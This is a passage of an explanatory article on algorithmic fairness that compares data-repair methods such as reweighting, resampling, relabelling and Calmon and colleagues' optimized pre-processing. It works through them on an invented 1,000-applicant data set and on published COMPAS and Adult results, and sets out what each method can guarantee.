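# Repairing historical data or constraining the learner: what each approach to fair prediction can guarantee

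## The problem, the fairness measures and a worked data set

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who receives a loan, an interview, a place or a visit from an inspector. A training procedure, the *learner*, produces such a model by searching historical data for a rule, the *predictor*, that predicts an outcome. Each record in the data contains a person's features (such as income or an exam score), *protected attribute* (membership of a group, such as sex or race) and outcome label (positive or negative). If one group has fewer positive labels than another, a predictor that fits the records well will usually favour the group with more. Researchers in fair prediction study how to measure that disparity, how to reduce it and what they can guarantee about the result.

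*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes an early case that involved no machine learning in the modern sense. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to screen applicants. A member of staff had studied how the human selectors chose, and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination, which may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants each year. The program reproduced the panel's bias and, as the editorial stresses, added none of its own.

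A learner makes the same kind of copy automatically. Ordinary training rewards only agreement with the labels, so a predictor that departs from the pattern in the labels, including any disparity between groups, tends to score worse. In *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019) trained decision trees on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark of demographic records with a label for income above $50,000. Women had that label at 0.36 times the rate of men in both the records and the trees' predictions.

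### A worked data set

An invented data set of 1,000 applicants illustrates the mechanism. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and have one feature, a score that is either high or low. The positive label might stand for a repaid loan or a completed degree.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 360 | 270 | 90 | 75% |
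| A | Low | 240 | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| B | High | 120 | 80 | 40 | 66.7% |
| B | Low | 280 | 20 | 260 | 7.1% |

Group A has 300 positives among 600 people, and group B has 100 among 400. The *base rate*, the share of a group whose label is positive, is 50% in A and 25% in B. We assume for now that future applicants come in the same proportions, so we can ignore sampling error.

A predictor that receives only the group and the score cannot tell apart two people in the same row of the table. The most accurate rule based on these inputs accepts everyone in rows where more than half of the people are positive and rejects everyone in the other rows. Here, it accepts everyone with a high score and rejects everyone with a low one. It correctly accepts 270 and 80 positives and correctly rejects 210 and 260 negatives, 820 people in all, so its accuracy is 82%.

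The predictor's *selection rate*, the share of a group that it accepts, is 60% in A (360 of 600) and 30% in B (120 of 400). The gap between the groups is therefore 30 percentage points, up from 25 in the labels. The predictor has to treat everyone in a row alike, and in each group it accepts a fifth more people than there are positives. This widens the gap in percentage points but leaves B's rate at half of A's.

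### Deleting the protected attribute

An obvious remedy, withholding the protected attribute from the learner to produce a *group-blind predictor*, changes nothing on the worked data set. The best rule already accepts high scores and rejects low scores in both groups, so a learner given only the score will find the same rule, with the same 82% accuracy and the same selection rates of 60% and 30%.

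The score is a weak clue to group membership. Guessing "A" for every high score and "B" for every low one would be correct for 640 of the 1,000 applicants, barely more than the 600 for guessing "A" every time. But high scores are twice as common in A as in B, and the score predicts the label within each group, so any accurate rule will rely on it.

In practice, the remaining features often identify the group much more accurately than that. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding, where a test on other features is in effect a test of group membership. They cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own entry would not hide his interest. The best-known example is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because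 of who lives there. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, give zip code as a feature that often correlates with race. In Rotterdam, which scored welfare recipients for fraud risk between 2017 and 2021, the model used language skill, a possible proxy for ethnicity according to *rotterdam risk score*. The application form at St George's had no question about race, but the program used surname and place of birth.

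Using a surname, which has little to do with medical ability, is morally different from using a score that predicts the outcome in both groups. Deletion fails in either case, though, and it also prevents anyone from comparing the groups, because that requires knowing who belongs to which. After the St George's inquiry, the commission recommended *adding* a question on racial origin to the application form so that schools could monitor whom they rejected.

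### The fairness measures

Write G for the group, Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 for positive or accepted. *Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The unconstrained rule misses it by 30 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the label into account. *Equal opportunity* requires equal acceptance rates among the people whose label is positive:

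P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The unconstrained rule accepts 270 of A's 300 positives (90%) and 80 of B's 100 (80%). *Equalized odds* requires these rates to be equal, and also requires equal acceptance rates among the negatives (Y = 0). The rule accepts 90 of 300 negatives in A (30%) and 40 of 300 in B (13%), so it favours A among both positives and negatives.

The *statistical rate* measures how close a rule comes to demographic parity. It is the lower group's positive rate divided by the higher group's, and it equals 1 under exact parity. A common threshold is 0.8, after the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines on employee selection, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. (The threshold's legal footing is now in dispute, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest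 on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute.) The worked rule has a statistical rate of 30/60 = 0.5, well below the threshold. The ratio depends on which outcome one counts. Acceptance rates of 90% and 72% give a ratio of exactly 0.8 and pass, but the second group is rejected nearly three times as often as the first (28% against 10%).

Celis and colleagues define the statistical rate both for a distribution of records and for a classifier's outputs. The first definition measures fairness in the data, using the recorded label in place of the prediction.

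| Measure | On the historical labels | On the unconstrained rule's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rate, A and B | 50% and 25% | 60% and 30% |
| Statistical rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance among positives, A and B | 100% and 100% | 90% and 80% |
| Acceptance among negatives, A and B | 0% and 0% | 30% and 13% |

The two statistical rates agree here by coincidence, but the 100s and 0s result from having a single label column. Such data satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds automatically, because each label is compared with itself. These two measures are informative about data only if the records hold both a past decision and a later outcome. We can then calculate what share of the people with positive outcomes the old decision-makers had accepted. Many records lack the later outcome for exactly the people of interest, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would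 have repaid.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use, and the worked data illustrate part of the disagreement. Demographic parity does not constrain which members of each group a predictor accepts. A lender could accept all 360 high scorers in A and 240 low scorers in B, reject every high scorer in B, and still select 60% of each group. Dwork and colleagues gave similar examples to show that parity between groups can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. Hardt and colleagues add that such cases can arise without malice when there is little training data on the smaller group. They also object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor. In the worked data, a predictor that made no mistakes would select 50% of A and 25% of B, a statistical rate of 0.5, while satisfying equalized odds completely.

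That second objection depends on the labels being accurate. If they are wrong in a way that disfavours B, reproducing them perfectly is not desirable. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity when labels are untrustworthy, but warns that it is misleading when base rates really differ.

When base rates differ, a predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it carries no information about the label, so a useful predictor can satisfy at most one of them. Suppose a predictor satisfies equalized odds, accepting a share t of the positives and a share f of the negatives in both groups. It then selects 0.5t + 0.5f of A and 0.25t + 0.75f of B. The difference is 0.25(t − f), and demographic parity requires it to be zero. This happens only when t = f, which means the predictor accepts positives and negatives at the same rate and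 is therefore uninformative.

### Three points of intervention

Someone who wants to change these numbers can act before, during or after training. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) use this standard division in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. In an earlier review they cite, 123 of the 341 studies covered methods applied before training, 212 during and 56 after, with some overlap.

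*Pre-processing* means changing the training data and then training a model in the usual way. In the worked data set, one could give B's positive records more weight until both groups have the same weighted base rate. This *reweighting* leaves the contents of each record unchanged, while other methods edit labels or features. The learning algorithm applied to the repaired data is called a *downstream learner*, and the person who uses it need not know about the repair.

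An *in-training intervention* (called "in-processing" in the literature) leaves the records as they are and builds a fairness constraint or penalty into the training procedure. For example, the learner might search only among rules whose selection rates differ by at most 5 percentage points and return the most accurate one.

*Post-processing* adjusts the outputs of a finished predictor, for example with a separate threshold for each group. To make the unconstrained rule satisfy equal opportunity, a lender could randomly reject one in nine of A's high scorers. That removes 40 acceptances, on average 30 of them positive and 10 negative, so the acceptance rate among A's positives drops from 90% to 80% and matches B's. Accuracy falls from 82% to 80%. This adjustment requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made, and a decision-maker may not have that information or be free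 to use it.

### What a guarantee must specify

All three kinds of method are advertised as "removing bias", a claim that cannot be checked. A guarantee has to specify a numerical property, whether it belongs to the data or to the predictor, the population on which it holds, and the probability that it holds. An accuracy guarantee also needs a benchmark. The highest possible accuracy for rules that use only score and group is 82%, but a third feature might raise it.

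Because the same measure applies to both data and predictor, it is easy to overlook that repaired data can score well while a predictor trained on it scores worse. Celis and colleagues tested an older reweighting method on Adult and raised the statistical rate of the data from 0.36 to 0.97, but decision trees trained on the reweighted data reached only 0.85. On a large version of COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute, the same method brought the data to 0.99 and the classifier to only 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

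A guarantee also differs from a good experimental result. Celis and colleagues' method builds a new distribution from which to draw training records, and they prove a lower bound on that distribution's statistical rate. On Adult the bound was only 0.23, while the measured rate was 0.97. On a small version of COMPAS the figures were 0.85 and 0.98. The experiments are encouraging, but someone with a new data set can rely in advance only on the theorem, which applies to the data and not to any classifier.

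Agarwal and colleagues define demographic parity and equalized odds "under a distribution", so whether a predictor satisfies them depends on the population. A predictor can satisfy a constraint on the training records and violate it on a fresh sample from the same source. It can also satisfy the constraint on a fresh sample and violate it on next year's applicants, if they differ from last year's. The City of Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on historical data to select welfare applications for closer investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. According to a summary of their work on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city revised the model after tests showed bias. Some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the model on live applications, and it abandoned the system.

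Fairness guarantees are probabilistic because nobody observes the true distribution. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that groups are large and balanced enough for the relevant rates to be known almost exactly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the habit of comparing a single fairness score with a fixed threshold, since much of the score may be noise in small groups.

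The worked data set is small enough for this to matter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that for a rule fixed in advance and n independent people, the observed acceptance rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the margin for the selection rate in B, where n = 400, is 6.8 points. For the acceptance rate among B's positives, n is only 100 and the margin grows to 13.6 points, wider than the 10-point gap to be detected. The bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 8 points instead of 13.6, but the order of magnitude is right. The same 1,000 records therefore support a much stronger guarantee about demographic parity than about equal opportunity.

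Even these margins are too narrow if the learner chose its rule using the same records. Among many candidate rules, some will look fair on a given sample by luck, and a search for fair-looking rules will tend to find them. A guarantee for the chosen rule therefore has to cover every rule in the *hypothesis class*, the set the learner chooses from. For a given number of records, the guarantee weakens as this class grows richer.

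## Reweighting, resampling and relabelling historical records

The simplest repairs to historical data aim at a single number, the gap between the groups' base rates, which is 25 percentage points in the worked data set. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three ways to close it before training. Reweighting changes how much each record counts, resampling changes how many copies of it the learner receives, and relabelling changes the recorded outcome. (They call reweighting "reweighing" and relabelling "massaging".)

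Two requirements shaped these methods. The finished predictor should not need the protected attribute to make a decision, because using it then can expose the decision-maker to a charge of reverse discrimination. The predictor should also accept about as many people as the historical data label positive, since a bank has limited money to lend and a university has limited places. All the repairs therefore use the protected attribute only during training, and leave the data in the worked example with 400 positives in 1,000.

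When Kamiran and Calders deleted the protected attribute before training decision trees, the gap in selection rates between groups stayed at about 17 points on the Adult dataset but fell by roughly half, from 35 points, on Dutch census data.

### Reweighting

If group and label were independent, the share of records with group g and label y would be P(g)P(y). In the worked data 60% of applicants belong to A and 40% of all applicants are positive, so independence would put 24% of the records, or 240, among A's positives. The data contain 300. The weight W(g, y) corrects the share of each combination:

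W(g, y) × P(g, y) = P(g) × P(y), so W(g, y) = P(g)P(y) / P(g, y)

| Group and label | Records | Expected under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| A, negative | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| B, positive | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| B, negative | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

The weights give each combination of group g and label y the share P(g)P(y). Adding up the two labels gives P(g), so each group keeps its original size. The weighted base rate of group g is then P(g)P(positive) / P(g) = P(positive), which is the same for every group. In the worked data, it is 240/600 in A and 160/400 in B, or 40% in both.

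Other weights would also equalize the base rates. Tripling the weight of B's positives and keeping all other weights at 1 brings both base rates to 50%, but it also raises the overall share of positives to 50% and B's share of the data from 40% to 50%. Kamiran and Calders' formula gives the only set of weights, one per combination of group and label, that makes group and label independent and preserves both shares. For exact parity, Celis and colleagues deliberately give up the original group shares by dropping the factor P(g), so that the two groups count equally. On the worked data, this gives weights of about 0.67 for A's positives, 2 for B's positives and 1 for all negatives, and both base rates are again 40%.

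Most learners minimize a total loss over the training records, and each record's weight multiplies its contribution to that total. A mistake on a positive from B therefore adds twice as much to the loss as the same mistake on a positive from A. Learners that work from counts, such as decision trees, add up weights instead of records. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that with one binary protected attribute and a binary label, the method computes only four distinct weights, however many records there are. A's 270 high-scoring positives and 30 low-scoring ones all get a weight of 0.8 because the formula doesn't use the score.

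The formula fails when a combination is missing, because it divides by zero, and becomes fragile when a combination is rare. If B had 10 positives instead of 100, with its size unchanged, each would get a weight of 12.4, much higher than the weights in the worked example. Those ten people would count as 124, and anything unusual about them would be magnified too.

Reweighting can handle three or more groups, as Agarwal and colleagues note, whereas relabelling in its original form handles only two. Continuous labels, such as loan size, need an extra step because each value may occur only once, which makes the observed shares useless. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the shares with estimated probability densities. In ordinary classification, its method reduces to Kamiran and Calders' weights.

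### Resampling

Reweighting is useful only if the model can use the weights, as Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) stress in *BiMi Sheets*. For other learners, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set in which each combination of group and label is as large as it would be if group and label were independent. In the worked data, the new set has 240 positives and 360 negatives from A, and 160 positives and 240 negatives from B. The learner then trains on these 1,000 records in the usual way.

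Uniform sampling draws the records in each combination at random with replacement, so a record may appear several times or not at all. The method fixes the sizes of the four combinations in advance, so the base rates are exactly 40%, but the mix of features within each combination varies from run to run. The 160 draws from B's positives should contain 128 high scorers on average, but 118 or 138 would not be unusual. About 20 of B's 100 original positives will never be drawn, even though the method enlarges that combination. Uniform sampling is thus a noisy version of reweighting, and there is little reason to prefer it if the learner accepts weights.

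### Relabelling and preferential sampling

Relabelling turns some of A's positives into negatives and the same number of B's negatives into positives. Each pair of changes lowers A's base rate by 1/600 and raises B's by 1/400, closing the gap by 1/240. Removing a gap of 0.25 therefore takes 0.25 × 240 = 60 pairs. In general, the number of pairs is

M = gap × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total size)

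rounded up if necessary, which can leave a very slight gap in B's favour. Afterwards A has 240 positives among 600 people and B has 160 among 400.

Relabelling the 60 pairs changes 120 labels. Turning only 100 of B's negatives into positives would also equalize the base rates, at 50%. Kamiran and Calders' count is the minimum only for repairs that keep the total number of positives fixed.

To choose the records, they first train a preliminary model, the *ranker*, on the unrepaired data and use it to estimate each person's probability of a positive label. They sort B's negatives from the highest estimate down and A's positives from the lowest up, and flip the first M records on each list. They aim to change the labels closest to the model's decision boundary, usually a probability of 0.5 according to *fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software package for such repairs. The model is least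 certain about these cases, so changing them should do the least damage to accuracy. In Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants, it is enough to flip one pair, a rejected woman with an estimate of 40% and an accepted man with one of 69%.

The worked data show that the records at the top of a list need not be near the boundary. A ranker that receives only group and score can at best estimate each record's chance of being positive as the share of positives in its row of the original table. In A, relabelling first flips the 30 low-scoring positives, whose estimate is 12.5%, and then 30 of the 270 high-scoring ones. In B, it first flips the 40 high-scoring negatives, whose estimate is 66.7%, and then 20 of the 260 low-scoring ones. So 70 of the 120 changes replace a label that conflicted with the ranker's estimate with one that matches it, and the other 50 are arbitrary picks among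 records with tied estimates.

If the label stands for a repaid loan, the repaired data now record 40 high scorers in B as having repaid when they did not, and 30 low scorers in A as having defaulted when they repaid. Kamiran and Calders themselves call the method "rather intrusive". It is easier to defend when the label records a past decision, such as whether a company hired someone, and the decision-makers favoured A in close cases. Even then, the ranker has been trained on the disputed labels, so it may misidentify the close cases.

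*Preferential sampling* uses the same ranker without rewriting any outcome. It aims for the same four sizes as uniform sampling but duplicates and removes records in the ranker's order. In the worked data it drops the 40 high-scoring negatives in B and 20 low-scoring ones, and duplicates B's positives starting with the lowest-scoring. No record is false, but 120 people disappear from the training set and another 120 appear twice. Kamiran and Calders choose this order because they consider people near the boundary most likely to have suffered or profited from discrimination. This is a substantive assumption about who was treated unfairly. They decline to make such an assumption when they evaluate accuracy, and score predictors against the original labels.

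### What the repairs leave alone

None of these methods changes a feature, so a postcode that identifies a group still does. Reweighting also preserves the distribution of scores among people with the same group and label, so 90% of A's positives and 80% of B's have high scores both before and after. But it changes the balance of labels within each group, so high scorers fall from 60% to 54% of A's total weight and rise from 30% to 40% of B's. The score therefore still helps predict group membership, but less well than before.

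The label's relation to the score does change. The table shows the share of positives in each row of the worked data after each repair. On average, uniform sampling gives the same shares as reweighting.

| Group and score | Original | Reweighting | Relabelling | Preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 75% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| A, low | 12.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| B, high | 66.7% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
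| B, low | 7.1% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All of A | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All of B | 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At each score, A has the larger share of positives in the original data, but B has the larger share after the repairs. This happens because much of the 25-point gap in base rates comes from the difference in scores between the groups. If B's applicants had the same share of positives as A's at each score, B's base rate would be 31.25%, still 18.75 points below A's. The repairs remove the whole 25-point gap, which is possible only if B has a larger share of positives than A at a given score.

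Removing the whole gap may be right if the score is itself a product of unfair treatment, but Kamiran and Calders concede that their target is often too strict. In their example, an insurer refuses drivers with several past accidents. This may exclude more men than women, which they regard as acceptable because the accident record explains the difference. They leave a method that allows for such explanations to future work. The accuracy of the labels also matters. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that reweighting may partly correct a base rate that is too low because of missed diagnoses, but distorts one that is accurate.

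Celis and colleagues object that reweighting and resampling work only with existing records, so a combination of features that never occurs in the data still has no weight after the repair. This hardly matters with one binary score, but their larger version of COMPAS has about 140 billion possible combinations, nearly all of them absent from the records.

### What the guarantee covers

Reweighting guarantees that the groups have equal weighted base rates on the records that supplied the four counts, so the statistical rate of the labels is exactly 1. Relabelling and both kinds of resampling achieve the same for the repaired records, up to rounding. The result holds with certainty for any features and any sample size, provided every combination of group and label that needs a weight occurs in the data.

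The identity does not extend to other records, even from the same source. Suppose a fresh sample of 1,000 applicants matched the worked data except that B had 110 positives instead of 100. With the old weights, B's base rate would be 43.1% and A's still 40%. Celis and colleagues measured a statistical rate of 0.97 on Adult for Kamiran and Calders' weights, instead of the 1 that the identity implies, because of the same kind of sampling error. They measured the rate on 10,000 records drawn at random from the weighted data.

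The identity also does not involve a predictor. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on repaired data is "likely" to discriminate less, and they support this with experiments. In the worked example, the most accurate rule on the reweighted data still accepts every high scorer and no one else, so it selects 60% of A and 30% of B.

Xi and Yu's theorem concerns equalized odds instead of base rates, but it too is about the training data, and it requires the features to be independent of the group among people with the same label. The data in the worked example violate that condition, because 90% of the positives in group A have high scores, compared with 80% in group B.

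People who use these methods may not learn any of this from the software. Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, and found no statement of what reweighting guarantees or which definition of fairness it is meant to satisfy.

The guarantee also covers only the groups used in the formula. Weights that equalize the base rates of women and men can leave a gap between Black women and white women, and Kamiran and Calders warn that one of these subgroups may be favoured while women as a whole are not. Treating each combination of sex and race as a separate group extends the identity to all of them, but makes the counts smaller and the weights more extreme.

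## Distortion and how to limit it when repairing data

"Minimal distortion" in a data repair can refer to two quantities. *Distributional divergence* is the distance between the original distribution of records and the repaired one. *Individual distortion* is the expected size of the change to one person's record. A repair can preserve the distribution exactly and still change individual records drastically. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a thought experiment in which each person keeps their group but gets the features and label of someone drawn at random from the whole population.

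In the worked data set, 35% of all applicants have a high score and a positive label, 13% a high score and a negative label, 5% a low score and a positive label, and 47% a low score and a negative label. After the random draw, both groups have these proportions on average. The overall distribution of scores and labels is unchanged, so the divergence is zero, and both groups have a base rate of 40%, so the labels have perfect parity. However, the records no longer contain any information about the people they belong to. About 64% of applicants receive a different score, label or both, and the rest keep theirs only by chance.

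### The smallest possible divergence

The most common measure of distributional divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Measured from the original distribution P to the repaired distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) ln [P(r) / Q(r)]

where the sum runs over every possible record r. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite if the repair eliminates a kind of record that the original data contain. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

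Among all repairs that make label and group independent, Kamiran and Calders' reweighting has the smallest KL divergence in this direction. To see why, write a record as a group g, features x and a label y. Independence means that Q(g, y) = Q(g)Q(y). The divergence then splits into one part for group and label and another for the features, by a standard identity that *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) applies to a related problem:

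KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(g, y) ln [P(g, y) / Q(g)Q(y)] + Σ P(g, y) KL(P(x | g, y) ‖ Q(x | g, y))

The second sum cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when the repair preserves the distribution of features among people with the same group and label. Multiplying and dividing by P(g)P(y) inside the first logarithm breaks the first sum into three terms:

I(G; Y) + KL(P(g) ‖ Q(g)) + KL(P(y) ‖ Q(y))

Here I(G; Y) = Σ P(g, y) ln [P(g, y) / P(g)P(y)] is the *mutual information* of group and label, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It depends only on the original data, so no choice of repair can reduce it. The other two terms are zero exactly when the repair preserves the group sizes and the overall share of positives. Reweighting meets all these conditions, and no other repaired distribution does. Its divergence is therefore the minimum, I(G; Y), which in the worked data is

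0.3 ln(0.30/0.24) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.36) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.16) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.24) = 0.032 nats

The random draw has a divergence of 0.048 nats on this scale. It scored zero before only because Calmon and colleagues leave the group out when they compare the distributions. Relabelling and preferential sampling have infinite divergence because either repair leaves group A with no low-scoring positives.

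A small KL divergence between the original and repaired data limits how much the repair can change a rule's measured accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, use the fact that a fixed rule's accuracy on two distributions differs by at most their *total variation distance* (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), which is at most √(KL/2). In the worked data, reweighting gives a total variation distance of 0.12 and a KL bound of 0.127, so no rule's accuracy can change by more than 12 percentage points. The accuracy of the rule that accepts every high scorer falls by only 1.6 points, from 82% on the original data to 80.4% on the reweighted data.

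Whether reweighting is the minimal repair depends on the measure of distortion. Doubling the weight of B's positives and cutting the weight of its negatives by a third would equalize the base rates at 50%, with a total variation of only 0.10. With KL divergence, the result also depends on the direction. Asiaee and Aryan measure it from the repaired distribution to the original, as does *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021), which rejects the other direction as much less practical to compute. In the worked data, reweighting has a divergence of 0.0337 nats from repaired to original. A slightly different repair, which reduces both B's share of the data and the overall share of positives from 40% to about 39.4%, has a divergence of 0.0335. The difference is negligible here, and if the repair has to preserve both shares, reweighting is optimal in either direction.

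A more serious limitation is that independence between label and group may be the wrong target. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the nearest distribution on which the best classifier is exactly fair, however its two kinds of error are weighted. If a single feature is normally distributed within each combination of group and label, equal base rates are only one of their conditions for equal opportunity. Both groups must also have the same gap between the feature's averages for positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations, and the same ratio between the spreads of positives and negatives. Reweighting cannot meet these last two conditions because it does not change the feature distributions within each combination. Finding the nearest suitable distribution is also harder because the problem is no longer convex.

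### A limit on the change to each record

Reweighting edits no record, so its individual distortion is zero. Repairs that edit records need an explicit limit, and Calmon and colleagues build one into an optimization problem. Their repair is a randomized rule. For a person in group g with features x and label y, it specifies the probability p(x̂, ŷ | g, x, y) of receiving each possible new record (x̂, ŷ). The group itself stays unchanged. The problem is to choose these probabilities so as to

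minimize Δ(p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y))

subject to

J(p(Ŷ = y | G = g), p_T(y)) ≤ ε for every g and y

E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | G = g, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every g, x and y

The objective Δ is a divergence between distributions, such as KL or total variation. The first constraint limits discrimination by keeping each group's rate of each label close to a target p_T, such as the rate in the whole population, with closeness measured by J(p, q) = |p/q − 1|. Another version compares every pair of groups directly. Setting ε = 0.25 there amounts to applying the four-fifths rule to negative labels as well as positive ones.

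The second constraint limits individual distortion. The function δ measures the distortion caused by each possible change, with zero for leaving a record alone, and c caps the expected distortion. The cap applies separately to every combination of group, features and label, and Calmon and colleagues allow a different cap for each. A cap on the population average alone would permit severe changes to a few unusual people. In the worked data, relabelling makes 120 changes, an average of only 0.12 per person, but all 30 of A's low-scoring positives are certain to lose the positive label.

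Suppose instead that the scores are fixed, that changing a label costs 1, and that c = 0.2. Each person's label can then change with a probability of at most 20%. Flipping each of A's positives and each of B's negatives with that probability changes an expected 60 labels in each direction and brings both base rates to 40%. The expected total is again 120 changes, but the risk is spread evenly over 600 people. With c = 0.1, the base rates can get no closer than 45% and 32.5%, a statistical rate of 0.72. No repair within that limit satisfies the four-fifths rule, which requires c to be at least about 0.13.

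The problem is convex under the mild conditions that Δ is convex and J is quasiconvex in the repaired distribution, because that distribution and the expected distortion are both linear in the unknown probabilities. When J compares pairs of groups, it has to be quasiconvex in both arguments jointly. KL divergence, total variation and the ratio measure all qualify. Every local optimum is then global, and a standard solver can find the best repair or establish that none exists.

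The discrimination and distortion limits generalize differently to new people. Calmon and colleagues prove that on new records from the same source, with probability 1 − β, the discrimination limit worsens by an amount of order √(log(n/β)/n), where n is the number of training records. The constants are larger when there are more possible records and when the smallest combination of group and label is rarer. The distortion limit does not worsen, because it is a property of the repair rule and holds for any population. But a new applicant has no label yet, so the repair has to average over both possible labels, and the distortion limit then holds only on that average. The repair also requires knowing the applicant's group.

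### The COMPAS run and the choice of costs

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 COMPAS records. The features were age category, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge. The label recorded whether the person reoffended, and the four groups combined race and gender. They set a prohibitive penalty of 10,000 for moving someone by more than one category of age or prior crimes, or for recording a reoffence that had not happened. Moving one category in either feature carried a penalty of 1. Changing the charge between felony and misdemeanour carried a penalty of 2, and so did deleting a recorded reoffence.

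With a distortion limit of c = 0.25, no solution existed once the discrimination limit fell to about 0.2. When the discrimination limit was above 0.59, the original data already satisfied it. The main run used a looser distortion limit of 0.5 and a tighter discrimination limit of 0.1. The optimal repair had a KL divergence of 0.021 and changed the recorded reoffending rates as follows.

| Group | Before repair | After repair |
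|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| White men | 0.430 | 0.404 |
| African-American women | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| White women | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The men's rates end up 10% above the rate for white women, the most the discrimination limit allows. A small distance between distributions can involve large changes to one group's records. Here the KL divergence is only 0.021, yet the repair deletes the recorded reoffence of nearly a third of the African-American men who had one.

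The costs also explain the point at which solutions run out. Adding reoffences is practically forbidden, so the only way to close the gap is to delete them. If a deletion costs 1, a limit of 0.25 allows at most a quarter of reoffences to be deleted. This lowers the rate for African-American men to 0.445, which is 21% above the rate for white women and matches the reported threshold of about 0.2. However, the paper gives the cost of a deletion as 2. At that cost, solutions would run out at about 0.41, and the main run could not have reduced the rate for African-American men below 0.445. The published results therefore contradict the stated cost of 2 but are consistent with a cost of 1.

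The discrepancy matters because the penalties for changing records determine which repairs are possible, and nobody outside the research team had a say in them. Calmon and colleagues write that they chose the values for demonstration, "to be reasonable to our judgement", and that practitioners can adjust them. In their second experiment, on Adult, raising a person's recorded income carried no penalty, while the probability of lowering it was capped at 10%. In both experiments, the changes with low penalties are the ones that benefit the person concerned. Favouring that person is defensible, but it ignores other people with an interest in the records. If a reoffence is deleted, the defendant benefits, but a judge who relies on a risk score trained on those records may underestimate a real risk.

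Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, poses a related problem because someone has to define "similar". Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika suggest in their survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) that a regulator could impose the similarity measure or a civil rights organization could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. The same reasoning applies to distortion costs, but current software falls well short of this standard. Defrance and colleagues searched the documentation of the AIF360 version of Calmon and colleagues' method and could not find which data sets it suits or whether it offers any fairness guarantee.

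Even carefully chosen distortion penalties may leave no solution, because group and individual fairness can be incompatible, as Sharma and colleagues point out. The user then has to relax one of the limits. When the problem is infeasible, the user can at least see the conflict, whereas reweighting and relabelling never reveal it.

### The maximum-entropy method

Calmon and colleagues' method needs a probability for every pair of original and repaired records. With 36 combinations of features and label and four groups, the COMPAS run had 144 × 36 = 5,184 unknowns. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and Celis and colleagues could not run the method on their larger version of COMPAS. Their own four-step method avoids this problem by learning a distribution with only one parameter per binary attribute.

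1. Reweight the existing records so that their labels have a chosen statistical rate τ.
2. Mix the result with the uniform distribution over all possible records. The mixture, called the *prior*, is q = C·u + (1 − C)·w, where u is uniform, w is the reweighted data and C is between 0 and 1. This gives every possible record some probability, including those that never occur in the data.
3. Choose the average that each attribute should have in the repaired data. For example, the protected attribute can be set to one half, so that both groups are equally large, while the other attributes keep their original averages.
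4. Among all distributions with those averages, find the one with the smallest KL divergence to the prior. New training records are then random draws from it.

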